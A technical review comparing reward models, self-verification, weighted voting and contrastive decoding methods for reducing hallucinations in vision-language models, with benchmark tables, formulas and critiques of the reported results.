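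### What a reward model can learn from wording

In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three public sets of preference pairs and tested each model on all three. The sets cover similar tasks but differ in where the worse answer comes from. For VLFeedback, GPT-4V rated answers to the same question. For RLHF-V, people corrected the errors in a model's answers. POVID pairs standard answers with versions that have hallucinations inserted. Each reward model started as InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters, with its word-predicting layer replaced by one that outputs a single score.

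Reward models picked the preferred answer 91.4% of the time on average on test pairs from the dataset they were trained on, but 68.1% of the time on the other two datasets. The model trained on POVID did worst. It scored 100% on POVID's own test pairs but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. A model trained on 3,000 VLFeedback instructions reached 78.8% on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 reached 79.3%.

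The researchers then trained and tested reward models without images. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on familiar data, and the models still scored 99.5% on POVID. In a second test, which was closer to ordinary use, they trained the models with images and removed the images only for testing. Accuracy on familiar data fell by 2.8 points, so even these models had learned to rank most pairs without the images.

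Length is the most obvious cue. The preferred answer is the longer one in 67.8% of RLHF-V's training pairs but in only 31.5% of POVID's, so a model that learned to prefer long answers from the first set would usually choose the wrong answer in the second. But when Li and colleagues balanced the lengths in the test sets, the text-only models lost little accuracy, so they must also use subtler cues. The hallucinations inserted in POVID are often descriptions unrelated to the question. A model can learn that such descriptions mark a bad answer without learning to check whether they are true. In one case, slightly rewording both answers made the ordinary reward model and the text-only one prefer the wrong answer.

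To measure how much ordinary reward models depend on these cues, the researchers split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The ordinary reward models, which received the images, were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong. The gap ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points across the six combinations of training and test set. Any two models trained on the same data would probably show some gap, since some pairs are hard for both, so wording may not account for all 39.5 points. The image-removal tests don't have this weakness, and they also suggest that the reward models depend on wording.

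The hallucination reward that Mañas and colleagues used to choose between sentences shows a similar drop in accuracy on pairs from VLFeedback. It may also have learned some text-only shortcuts, but the drop is the only evidence for this, and new topics or different annotators could also lower accuracy. Scoring the same pairs with the images removed would distinguish these explanations.

### Training on the pairs that wording cannot settle

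Li and colleagues' remedy is to give more weight to pairs that a text-only model finds difficult. They train two reward models side by side, one with the images and one without. If the losses on a pair are $L$ for the model with images and $L_t$ for the text-only model, the pair's weight in training the first model is

$$\frac{L_t}{L + L_t}$$

If the wording alone reveals which response in a pair is preferred, the text-only loss might be 0.1 and the loss with the image 0.3, which gives a weight of 0.25. For a pair with a text-only loss of 1.5 and a loss with the image of 0.5, the weight is 0.75. If the image adds nothing and the two losses are equal, the weight is 0.5. The researchers discard the text-only model after training, so the finished reward model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one.

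Average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, but accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. Smaller versions of InternVL2, with two and four billion parameters, gained less on unfamiliar data (6.4 and 6.8 points).

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses from InternVL2-8B to each prompt. LLaVA-Bench, like MM-Vet, consists of open-ended questions about images. MMHal-V tests for hallucinations, using a grader that is also given the image. Higher scores are better in every column.

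| Reward model that picks the answer | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a single answer) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, ordinary | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, ordinary | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, ordinary | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

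Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons. It also fixed the two clear cases in which reranking with an ordinary reward model had given worse output than no reranking (RLHF-V on MM-Vet and POVID on LLaVA-Bench). Still, on the first two benchmarks, the ordinary model trained on VLFeedback beat the reweighted models trained on the other sets, so the choice of training data mattered at least as much as reweighting. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded all the answers, and an earlier OpenAI model had supplied VLFeedback's preferences. The two OpenAI models may favor similar wording, which could have helped the reward models trained on VLFeedback.

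### Models that choose among their own answers

A vision-language model can also act as its own verifier. In *Aha Moment Revisited*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers per question from each model and asked the same model to pick the best. They did this once with the image and once without it, and compared the results with majority voting. Of the six models they tested, all except Qwen2-VL-2B had been trained with reinforcement learning for visual reasoning. The table gives accuracy on 754 geometry problems from the GeoQA dataset.

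| Model | Greedy decoding | Verifying with the image | Verifying without it | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 13.8% | 16.3% | 15.6% | 16.0% |
| R1-VL-2B | 26.9% | 28.9% | 28.2% | 30.2% |
| R1-VL-7B | 39.7% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.2% |
| VLAA-Thinker-3B | 44.2% | 27.5% | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 48.3% | 44.3% | 46.2% | 52.1% |
| VL-Rethinker-7B | 60.1% | 59.9% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

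Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the verifier does better without the image is stronger than this table supports. Four of the six models do slightly better with the image, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, or at most about five questions. The two VLAA-Thinker models do better without it, by larger margins. With eight samples per question, three of the five reinforcement-trained models do better without the image, one does better with it and one scores the same.

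VLAA-Thinker-3B is the most striking case, scoring 16.7 points lower when it verified its own answers than with greedy decoding. With eight samples, its score fell further to 23.5% when it verified with the image, but rose to 48.3% with majority voting. The researchers attribute the losses of the two VLAA-Thinker models to a tendency to solve the problem again instead of choosing one of the answers. If so, the result reflects how well these models follow the verification prompt more than whether they use the image.

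The second benchmark was a 1,000-question subset of MathVista, which asks about diagrams, charts and photographs. The researchers tested five models with four and with eight samples, for ten comparisons in all. Verification was more accurate with the image in five comparisons and without it in the other five. Average accuracy was 58.5% with the image and 57.8% without. The differences for individual models were much larger and went in both directions. With four samples, including the image raised accuracy by 7.3 points for VLAA-Thinker-7B and lowered it by 4.5 points for R1-VL-7B. These results give no reason to withhold the image from a verifier, but they show that including it does not reliably improve accuracy.

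The case for majority voting is stronger. It won all ten comparisons on MathVista, with an average of 66.9%, and all five on GeoQA with eight samples. It lost narrowly to verification with the image for two of the six models in the table. Wu and colleagues also found that for 19.5% of the questions VL-Rethinker-7B got wrong, verification had rejected a sample that contained both the right answer and a visible attempt to check or correct the reasoning. For the other reinforcement-trained models, the share was between 2.7% and 13.0%.

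The advantage of voting may not extend to stronger models. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* compares voting with best-of-N on MathVista, using either model confidence or an external verifier to choose the best-of-N answer. Voting beat best-of-N by 4.3 to 7.1 points on three open models of seven or eight billion parameters. But best-of-N beat voting on two older commercial models, by 1.4 points on Gemini 2.0 Flash (85.8% against 84.4%) and by 4.3 on GPT-4o mini (72.5% against 68.3%).

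Self-criticism produced the same split between models. When each model reviewed and revised its own answer, Gemini's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 89.6% and GPT-4o mini's from 64.5% to 73.0%, while all three open models fell slightly below their starting accuracy. Two commercial models are too few to establish a trend, but the split is a reason not to assume that larger models share the failures of small open ones.

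The way that study combines scores may also have put best-of-N at a disadvantage. As described, the method averages the scores of samples that give the same answer, so an answer given by two samples with scores of 1 and 0.5 gets 0.75. An answer that appears five times therefore gets no credit for its frequency, which voting relies on.

### Checking the visual premises of a solution

Voting cannot correct a misreading that most samples share, so researchers have also tried to make verifiers check the image more directly. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) study process reward models, which score each step of a solution as well as the whole solution. One such model, VisualPRM, gave a good score to a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist. A low score is also ambiguous, because the step may contain bad algebra or the verifier may have misread the diagram.

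Their method, explicit visual premise verification (EVPV), tries to separate the two kinds of error:

1. The model solving the problem states, beside each step, the visual fact the step relies on, such as "the radius is 2", or states that it relies on none.
2. A second model reads the image and the question, without the solution, and lists measurements, relations and parts. It does this once per question, and all the candidate solutions share the list.
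3. A program compares the stated facts with the list and gives each one a support value between 0 and 1.
4. A verifier scores every step from −1 to 1. The program then shrinks the scores of steps that rely on the picture if the stated facts have poor support.

The program combines the support values $p_1, \dots, p_M$ into one reliability value for the whole solution. Apart from a small constant that prevents the logarithm of zero, this is their geometric mean:

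$$r = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_M\right)^{1/M}$$

One unsupported fact lowers $r$ sharply. With support values of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, $r$ is about 0.29, while the ordinary average is 0.68. This suits geometry, where a single misread length can ruin a solution.

The method then multiplies the score of each visual step by a factor $\alpha(r)$ between 0 and 1, which rises with $r$. If the factor is 0.1, a step with a score of 0.8 drops to 0.08, so a confident step that rests on a doubtful reading no longer helps the solution much. But a step with a score of −0.8 rises to −0.08. Low reliability shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so a solution that misreads the diagram and also reasons badly can end up with a higher score.

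Wang and colleagues trained a verifier, EVPV-PRM, from the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and tested it on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions with a label for each step. EVPV-PRM had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps) of 67.5, compared with 62.0 for VisualPRM. Adding EVPV to six general-purpose models acting as judges raised their scores by 0.7 points (GPT-4o mini) to 6.9 points (Qwen3-VL-235B).

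These gains probably come more from the list of facts, which the judges also received, than from the adjustment of scores. EVPV-PRM counts a step as correct if its score is above zero, and multiplying a score by a positive number cannot move it across zero. If the other judges use the same threshold, the adjustment changes no labels. Removing the list lowered EVPV-PRM to 62.1, about the level of VisualPRM.

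This verifier does use the image. Its score fell from 67.5 to 54.9 when the researchers removed the image but kept the list, and to 48.2 when they removed both. In a comparable test, Li and colleagues' reward models lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on familiar data, though the two measures use different scales.

The benefit for choosing between whole solutions is less clear. Three sizes of InternVL2.5 generated eight solutions per question on six visual reasoning benchmarks.

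| Model writing the solutions | One solution | Best of 8, VisualPRM | Best of 8, EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.84% | 41.40% | 41.67% |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 37.23% | 45.80% | 46.75% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 45.44% | 50.70% | 55.22% |

At eight billion parameters, EVPV-PRM leads VisualPRM by only 0.27 points overall. It is 7.8 points ahead on MathVista but 6.3 behind on MathVerse-VO, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The published overall scores are lower than the plain averages of the six benchmark scores, and those averages would put the lead at about 1.3 points. At 38 billion parameters, EVPV-PRM is ahead on all six benchmarks. The comparison leaves out majority voting, the baseline that did best in Wu and colleagues' tests, so it does not show whether either verifier beats choosing the most common answer.

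EVPV also depends on the solving model to report every visual fact its steps need. If the model reports that a step needs no visual fact when it does, the check misses that step. Because each solution has a single reliability value, one misread label also reduces the influence of every visual step, including those that don't use the label.

### Checking claims that several answers share

A verifier can check the facts on which candidate answers disagree instead of judging each answer as a whole. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to medical images. It breaks the candidate answers into claims about the type of scan, the part of the body, the view, the main finding and one further attribute. A table records whether each candidate asserts each claim, denies it or leaves it open, so checking one claim can support some candidates and count against others.

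In the ideal case, checking individual claims takes far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims, and exactly one combination is right. Six error-free checks, one per claim, identify it. Checking whole candidates one at a time would take 60 checks for a 95% chance of success. In practice, candidates rarely vary this much, and checks are sometimes wrong.

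The method therefore weights each kind of check by a number $\kappa$, which measures how well its results separate right candidates from wrong ones. If $s$ is a candidate's current score, a check changes it by

$$\text{logit}(s_{\text{new}}) = \text{logit}(s) \pm \log\frac{\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

where $\text{logit}(s)$ is $\log\frac{s}{1-s}$. The sign is plus for candidates that the result supports and minus for those it contradicts. At $\kappa = 0.5$ the check has no effect. Suppose the leading candidate has a score of 0.45 and a rival has 0.40, and a check favours the rival. With $\kappa = 0.62$ the scores become about 0.33 and 0.52, so the rival takes the lead. With $\kappa = 0.52$ they become 0.43 and 0.42, and the order stays the same.

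Each check uses part of a budget, from 1 unit for a structured lookup to 4 for a model's judgement of one claim and 8 for a judgement of a whole answer. The program repeatedly picks the check with the largest expected improvement in the top score per unit, until the budget runs out or no check seems worthwhile. With a budget of zero, it returns the majority answer.

Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B wrote 16 candidates per question, and the larger Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B carried out the checks. With a budget of 16, the method beat majority voting on all four medical benchmarks, though only by 0.26 to 0.58 points:

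| Benchmark | Gain over majority vote (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-Med | +0.26 | −0.47 to +0.99 |
| PathVQA | +0.43 | +0.05 to +0.81 |
| PMC-VQA | +0.58 | +0.19 to +0.97 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | +0.40 | −0.15 to +0.95 |

Two of the four intervals include zero. Zhang and colleagues also compared their choice of checks with random checks of single claims, and found a clear advantage only on VQA-Med (1.11 points). They estimated $\kappa$ on the same questions they used for evaluation, which may inflate the results.

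Weak checks explain much of the method's disappointing performance. When the larger model judged single claims from the whole image, $\kappa$ lay between 0.502 and 0.539, so its verdicts barely separated right candidates from wrong ones. It did better when judging whole answers, at 0.608 to 0.715, which counts against the method's premise that the parts of an answer are easier to verify than the whole. No choice of checks could have helped on 706 of the 1,333 MedXpertQA-MM questions where majority voting failed, because none of the 16 candidates was correct.

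### Weighting votes by confidence and attention

*VisConf* keeps majority voting but gives some samples more weight than others. It needs no separate verifier because it uses two signals from the model during generation. The first is confidence, which is high when the model's probabilities concentrate on a few possible next tokens. The second is visual engagement, the share of the model's attention that goes to the image instead of the prompt and the text already generated. The method averages each signal over the whole sample, rescales confidence relative to the other samples for the same question, and multiplies the two averages to get the sample's weight.

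It uses only the ranking that results. Among $N$ samples, the one with rank $i$ gets a vote of

$$w_i = \frac{N-i}{N-1}$$

so the best sample has a full vote and the worst has none. Suppose three of five samples answer "12" and two answer "15", but the two rank first and second. Their votes are 1 and 0.75, which gives "15" a total of 1.75. The other three votes are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, so "12" gets only 0.75 and loses, although it would win an ordinary majority vote.

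The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma4-E2B on three benchmarks, with 8, 16 and 32 samples per question. The method averaged 56.36% accuracy, against 55.38% for ordinary majority voting and 50.80% for a single sample. The strongest competing method, which weights votes by another measure of how much a sample refers to the image, reached 55.86%. The reported difference between the two methods was 0.49 points, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 0.66.

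Most of the accuracy still comes from agreement between samples. Choosing the single sample with the highest VisConf score averaged 53.78%, below ordinary majority voting. Even together, the two signals only weakly predict whether a sample is right. In the analysis of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, samples above the median on both were right 49.5% of the time, compared with 43.4% for samples below the median on both.

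The weighting helps most when many samples, but not a majority, give the right answer. For InternVL3-8B with 32 samples, the gain over ordinary voting was about one point on questions where one to four samples were right, and 12.2 points where 13 to 15 were right. Among all questions where a minority of samples were right, the method corrected 110 that voting had got wrong and missed 29 that voting had got right. If the language prior leads nearly every sample to the same mistake, the weighting can do little because so few samples contain the right answer.

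Attention to the image also doesn't prove that the model interpreted it correctly, since a model may repeatedly attend to a region because it has failed to interpret that region. The method needs the model's internal attention values, so it can't be used with commercial models that expose only their output.

### When the gain comes from the answer format

Small improvements over majority voting are easy to misread, because a selection method often changes more than which answer is selected. Zheng and Kurban demonstrate this with their own method in *It's the Decoding Format, Not the Perturbation* (August 2026). The method is based on the plausible idea that if an answer comes from the picture, the model should give it again after small changes to the picture, such as a crop, a masked background or a shift in brightness. An answer that depends on the language prior should be less stable.

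The method first samples eight answers with written-out reasoning. It then makes six altered versions of the image and samples four short answers, without reasoning, for each. An answer gains support each time it reappears among those 24 short answers. If the method beats a majority vote over the original eight, the gain could come from either the altered images or the added short answers. Zheng and Kurban therefore ran a control that samples the 24 short answers from the unaltered image instead and takes a majority vote over all 32 answers.

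| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Majority of 8 reasoned answers | With altered images | Control with the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 54.4% | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.6% | 26.0% | 25.3% |
| MMMU | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| ViLP | 53.2% | 52.3% | 53.7% |

The method's apparent 31.8-point gain on TextVQA comes entirely from the short answers, and the control scores slightly higher without altering any images. ViLP should have suited the method best, because its questions contrast an answer suggested by the language prior with answers that require the image, but the method scored below both alternatives there. The method showed no significant advantage over the control in any question category on any of the four benchmarks.

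The method did respond to the image, since replacing the altered images with blank ones in an earlier run cut its accuracy on TextVQA from 87.7% to 7.9%. Removing the image, as Li and colleagues did, can expose a scorer that relies on wording, but a scorer can depend heavily on the image and still be no help in choosing between answers.

The format effect was much smaller on LLaVA-OneVision-7B than on Qwen, with the control raising TextVQA accuracy only from 78.8% to 81.3%. Part of Qwen's gain may come from the scoring. The reasoned answers had a limit of 256 tokens and had to match an annotator's answer exactly, so an unfinished or badly extracted answer would count as wrong even if the model had read the text correctly.

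Zheng and Kurban did not test EVPV, Best-of-Evidence or VisConf, but their objection applies most to EVPV. EVPV asks the solving model to state a visual fact beside each step, which may change the solutions themselves. A majority vote over EVPV's eight solutions would show how much the verifier adds. The objection applies less to VisConf and Best-of-Evidence, because each chooses among the same samples, in the same format, as its majority-vote baseline.

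## Changing next-word scores by contrasting two passes

Reranking fails when every candidate contains the same mistake. Contrastive decoding acts earlier, by changing the scores used to choose each token, so it can promote a word that the model would otherwise rarely choose. Researchers first used it on text-only models, comparing a strong "expert" with a weaker "amateur" and boosting the tokens that the expert favoured more. In a vision-language model, the same network can serve as both expert and amateur. The amateur run, called the contrast pass, uses a weakened input, usually one that makes the image harder to use.

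### The rule and its assumption

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, introduced an early version for vision-language models, known as VCD. At each step, the model produces a normal logit $z_w$ and a contrast logit $z'_w$ for every token. The new logit is

$$\tilde z_w = (1+\alpha)\,z_w - \alpha\,z'_w = z_w + \alpha\,(z_w - z'_w)$$

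where $\alpha$ is the guidance strength. Setting it to zero gives ordinary decoding. As the second form of the equation shows, each token gets a bonus proportional to the drop in its logit when the image gets worse.

The method assumes that the contrast pass isolates the language prior. If a word still scores high when the image is blurred, the method attributes that score to the prior and subtracts it. When the score drops sharply, the method treats the word as based on the image.

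Suppose a photograph shows a fork but no knife, and the model is about to write "knife" because its normal logit is 2.3, against 2.0 for "fork". With $\alpha = 1$, the outcome depends on the contrast logits:

| Contrast logits | New logit for "fork" | New logit for "knife" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork 0.5, knife 1.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 2 × 2.3 − 1.5 = 3.1 | Fork |
| Fork 1.5, knife 0.5 | 2 × 2.0 − 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 × 2.3 − 0.5 = 4.1 | Knife |

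In the first row, weakening the image lowers "fork" by 1.5 and "knife" by only 0.8, so the rule corrects the error. In the second, "knife" drops by 1.8 and "fork" by only 0.5, so the rule increases the wrong word's lead from 0.3 to 1.6. This could happen if the model had mistaken a spoon for a knife. Blurring the spoon would lower the score for "knife", and the rule would then raise that score as if a knife had been visible.

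Writing $p$ for the present object and $a$ for the absent one, the present object's lead after the adjustment is

$$\tilde z_p - \tilde z_a = (z_p - z_a) + \alpha\,\big[(z_p - z'_p) - (z_a - z'_a)\big]$$

The present object gains on the absent one only if its score gap between the two passes is larger, which makes the bracket positive. It overtakes the absent object when $\alpha$ times the bracket exceeds that object's original lead. In the first row, the bracket is 0.7, so any $\alpha$ above about 0.43 is enough. In the second row, the bracket is −1.3, so increasing $\alpha$ widens the absent object's lead.

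Cho and Kim measured word scores in Qwen2.5-VL-7B at the steps where the model named an absent object. Removing the image lowered the best score among present objects by 1.74 and the best among absent ones by 1.21, so present objects gain only 0.53 for each unit of $\alpha$. They start 4.44 behind, so $\alpha$ would have to exceed 8 to close the gap. These are averages, and the best-scoring word may differ between the passes, so some steps would be much easier to correct. Still, the usual $\alpha$ of 1 looks too small for the typical error in that test.

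### Why the rule needs a plausibility constraint

Raising $\alpha$ is dangerous because the rule adds $\alpha$ times the difference between the normal and contrast logits, and that difference can be large even for a very unlikely token. If "zebra" has a normal logit of −5 and a contrast logit of −15, its new logit at $\alpha = 1$ is 5, which is higher than those of both "fork" and "knife". Leng and colleagues add that the contrast pass still gets grammar and common sense right, so subtracting its scores can penalise good words.

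Their remedy, taken from earlier work on text-only models, is the plausibility constraint. It keeps only the tokens in the set

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{head}} = \Big\{ w : p(w \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \ge \beta \max_{w'} p(w' \mid v, x, y_{<t}) \Big\}$$

and gives every other token a probability of zero. The probabilities come from the normal pass. With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, a token survives if it has at least a tenth of the top token's probability, which means a logit no more than about 2.3 below the top. "Fork", 0.3 below "knife", stays in. "Zebra", 7.3 below, drops out.

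The constraint can also remove the right answer. In Cho and Kim's averages, the highest-scoring object in the image scores 4.44 below the highest-scoring object not in it, so it has about 1.2% of that object's probability. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would exclude it however large $\alpha$ was. In practice, contrastive decoding can only choose among words to which the model already assigned a fairly high probability.

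At the other extreme, a $\beta$ of 1 leaves only the top token (barring ties), and the method becomes greedy decoding whatever the contrast pass contains. The constraint can therefore change results by itself. Leng and colleagues varied both settings with LLaVA-1.5 on MME, a benchmark of yes/no questions. They used the four question types that test for hallucinations (existence, count, position and colour), which have a combined maximum score of 800. Raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.5 increased the score from 577 to 635. When they varied $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 1, the score stayed between 578 and 592. They did not report results for the constraint without the contrast, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much the second pass contributed.

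### Noise on the image

VCD builds its contrast pass by adding random noise to the photograph in many small steps, as image generators do in training. Leng and colleagues first checked that noise makes models rely more on learned associations. As they added noise to a picture of a black banana among other fruit, the model gave less probability to "black" and more to "yellow" and "green". With noisy images, models also more often invented objects that are common in COCO or that usually appear with those in the picture, such as things found on a dining table.

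This supports half of the assumption, because noise does strengthen the prior. But noise also hides whatever visual detail caused a misreading, and the rule does not separate the two effects.

The noise schedule is worth checking before reproducing the method. The published formula keeps a fraction $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ of the image's signal at each step, with $\gamma$ set to 0.1. That would leave about 0.003% of the signal after 200 steps, but the experiments use 500 or 999 steps and hallucinations increase gradually as steps are added, so the software presumably adds noise more slowly than the formula implies.

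Leng and colleagues report that VCD improved accuracy on POPE by up to 5.8 points for LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL. Their baseline was direct sampling. For LLaVA-1.5 with seven billion parameters, they also tried other ways of picking the token, using POPE's random version:

| How the model picks tokens | Accuracy without VCD | Accuracy with VCD | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, temperature 1.5 | 79.3% | 87.0% | 7.7 |
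| Direct sampling | 83.3% | 87.7% | 4.4 |
| Top-p (0.9) | 84.9% | 87.8% | 2.9 |
| Top-k, temperature 0.7 | 85.2% | 87.9% | 2.8 |
| Greedy decoding | 87.1% | 88.5% | 1.4 |

VCD reaches nearly the same accuracy in every row, so the size of its gain depends mostly on how much accuracy random sampling had lost. Greedy decoding recovers most of that loss with a single pass per token.

Even the 1.4-point gain over greedy decoding came from more yes answers, not fewer hallucinations. Recall rose from 76.3% to 84.6%, while precision fell from 97.3% to 91.8%. On this set of 3,000 questions, the model gave about 124 more correct yes answers, but the number of times it claimed an absent object was present rose from roughly 31 to 114. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), one of several independent tests of these methods, argues that contrastive decoding fails to reduce object hallucinations at all.

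VCD's results on larger models are also less reliable than they look. On the same version of POPE, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 with 13 billion parameters rose from 83.3% with direct sampling to 87.4% with VCD. For InstructBLIP, however, the published VCD figures for the 13-billion and seven-billion models are identical, including the standard deviations, so one set is probably a copy of the other.

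Leng and colleagues used GPT-4V to grade free-text answers to 60 questions about 24 images. Their method raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy grade from 3.23 to 4.15 out of 10 and its detail grade from 3.54 to 3.85, again compared with sampling.

### An instruction that invites mistakes

The contrast pass can also keep the image intact and change the prompt. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) puts a phrase such as "You are a confused object detector" before the user's instruction. The paper tests this method, ICD, on MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP. Both models use a Q-Former, a small network between the vision encoder and the language model that extracts features from the image. In InstructBLIP, the Q-Former also takes the instruction as input, so a misleading instruction can change which features reach the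 language model.

The added phrase made the models invent more objects, especially common ones and those that often occur together. Even phrases meant to help, such as telling the model that it was an object detector, increased invented objects, though to a lesser extent. The contrast pass may therefore reflect the effect of an unfamiliar prompt as well as the language prior.

ICD's formula differs slightly from VCD's, and the difference matters:

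$$\tilde z_w = z_w - \lambda\, z'_w$$

VCD with $\alpha = 1$ ranks tokens as this formula would with $\lambda = 0.5$. Wang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which VCD approaches only when $\alpha$ is very large. At that setting, the ranking depends only on the difference between the two passes' scores, and the model's original preference affects the choice only through the plausibility constraint.

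A correct answer can then lose to a wrong one. Suppose the correct word, "fork", has a logit of 3.0 in the normal pass and "knife" has 2.0, while their contrast logits are 2.5 and 1.0. VCD gives them scores of 3.5 and 3.0, so "fork" still ranks first. ICD gives them 0.5 and 1.0, so "knife" ranks first. The constraint allows "knife" because it has 37% of the top token's probability in the normal pass.

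Wang and colleagues nevertheless report better results than both default sampling and VCD. On POPE's random questions about COCO images, InstructBLIP scored 80.7% with sampling, 84.5% with VCD and 86.4% with ICD. On the adversarial questions about images from A-OKVQA, a second dataset, ICD led VCD by only 0.1 points (74.4% against 74.3%). The InstructBLIP figures for sampling and VCD on POPE largely repeat those of Leng and colleagues, so Wang and colleagues probably did not run the three methods side by side.

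In COCO captions, 10.7% of the objects that InstructBLIP mentioned were absent from the image under sampling, 9.3% under VCD and 8.0% under ICD. The comparison does not include object recall, so shorter or more cautious captions could account for some of the improvement. ICD helped less with LLaVA-1.5, which has no Q-Former, so the phrase went into its language model's prompt.

### Keeping the wrong visual tokens, or none

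Three other methods from before 2025 act on the visual tokens or leave out the image entirely. Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the least informative visual tokens in the contrast pass. It discards the more important ones after the model's early layers, according to the survey *Beyond Tokens* by Wang and colleagues. Those layers have already processed the whole image, so the contrast pass retains some information about the scene.

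Attentional vision calibration (AvisC) uses the model's attention to find "blind tokens", visual tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information about the objects in question. It biases the contrast pass towards these tokens, so subtracting that pass's scores should reduce their influence on the answer.

M3ID uses the simplest method. According to *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), it compares the normal prediction with one made without any image, so the difference measures what the image adds. This comes closest to isolating the language prior, because the model can't misread an image it isn't given. Cho and Kim's figures are for this same comparison, and in their case the wrong word's lead was too large for a moderate $\alpha$ to overcome.

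The formula works the same way for text. If the contrast pass omits a document from the prompt but keeps the image, the formula amplifies the document's influence, even where the document contradicts the image.

### Disrupting attention between image and text

Removing the image completely may weaken the contrast pass too much. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Images Speak Louder*, tested this with Qwen2-VL-2B on HallusionBench, a set of yes/no questions designed to expose hallucinations and visual illusions. Accuracy was 60.7% with ordinary decoding, 53.8% when the contrast pass blocked all attention involving the image, 59.9% when it replaced the image with noise, and 61.1% when it replaced the image with a written caption. A contrast pass that loses too much of its input makes poor predictions for reasons unrelated to the language prior, and subtracting those predictions adds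 errors.

Cross-modal guidance only partly damages the contrast pass. It blocks the strongest half of the attention weights involving visual tokens in the layers that change their input most, since interfering with those layers should affect the output most. The model still receives the whole image but can't use the parts it was relying on most. The new scores follow the same contrastive rule, with $\alpha$ set to 0.3, or 0.1 on MME. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 61.4% on HallusionBench with this method, 0.7 points above ordinary decoding.

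Cao and colleagues compared the method with ordinary decoding, VCD and ConVis, which generates a new image from the model's caption and uses that image for the contrast pass. Their stated baseline settings combine a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.9 and a beam of five. The table shows accuracy on POPE:

| Model | Ordinary decoding | VCD | ConVis | Cross-modal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 86.3% |
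| InstructBLIP-7B | 85.2% | 84.9% | 85.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.4% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 88.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 89.6% | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.7% |

The gains over ordinary decoding are below one point, and VCD does better on Qwen2-VL-7B. Results on HallusionBench vary more. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 65.7% to 70.5%, while Qwen2-VL-7B stayed at 68.5%. InternVL2.5-8B gained 0.7 points overall, but the share of images for which it answered every question correctly fell from 43.1% to 36.7%.

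The paper's introduction reports a 7.1-point lead over VCD in accuracy on HallusionBench, but the largest lead in overall accuracy in the main results table is 3.6 points, on InternVL2.5-8B. It is safer to rely on the table's figures.

### Weakening only the relevant evidence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Contrast Where It Matters* that hallucination is only partly a failure to use the image, which is mainly how the methods above treat it. In their test, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly answered yes to 453 of 1,500 adversarial POPE questions about absent objects. For each error, they looked for an object in the image that might have misled the model, such as a motorcycle when the question was about a bicycle, and covered it up.

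In the 136 cases that met the strictest criteria, hiding the suspected object corrected 23.5% of the errors, while hiding another area of the same size corrected 2.2%. Some false answers therefore depend on real visual evidence for the wrong thing. As with the spoon taken for a knife, a contrast pass that removes this evidence can strengthen the false answer.

Li and colleagues' method, visual evidence-guided decoding (VEGD), tries to control which part of the picture each pass uses:

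1. The model reads the image and question once. Software selects six attention heads (units that each weigh the input differently) that look at compact areas of the image, and averages them into a map of relevant evidence.
2. It covers the areas with above-average scores in a second copy of the image, leaving the rest of the scene intact.
3. While the model writes, the software strengthens attention to the mapped area in the final seven layers of both passes. The normal pass sees the evidence there, and the contrast pass sees a blank patch.
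4. It measures how far the two sets of token probabilities differ and chooses between two scoring rules.

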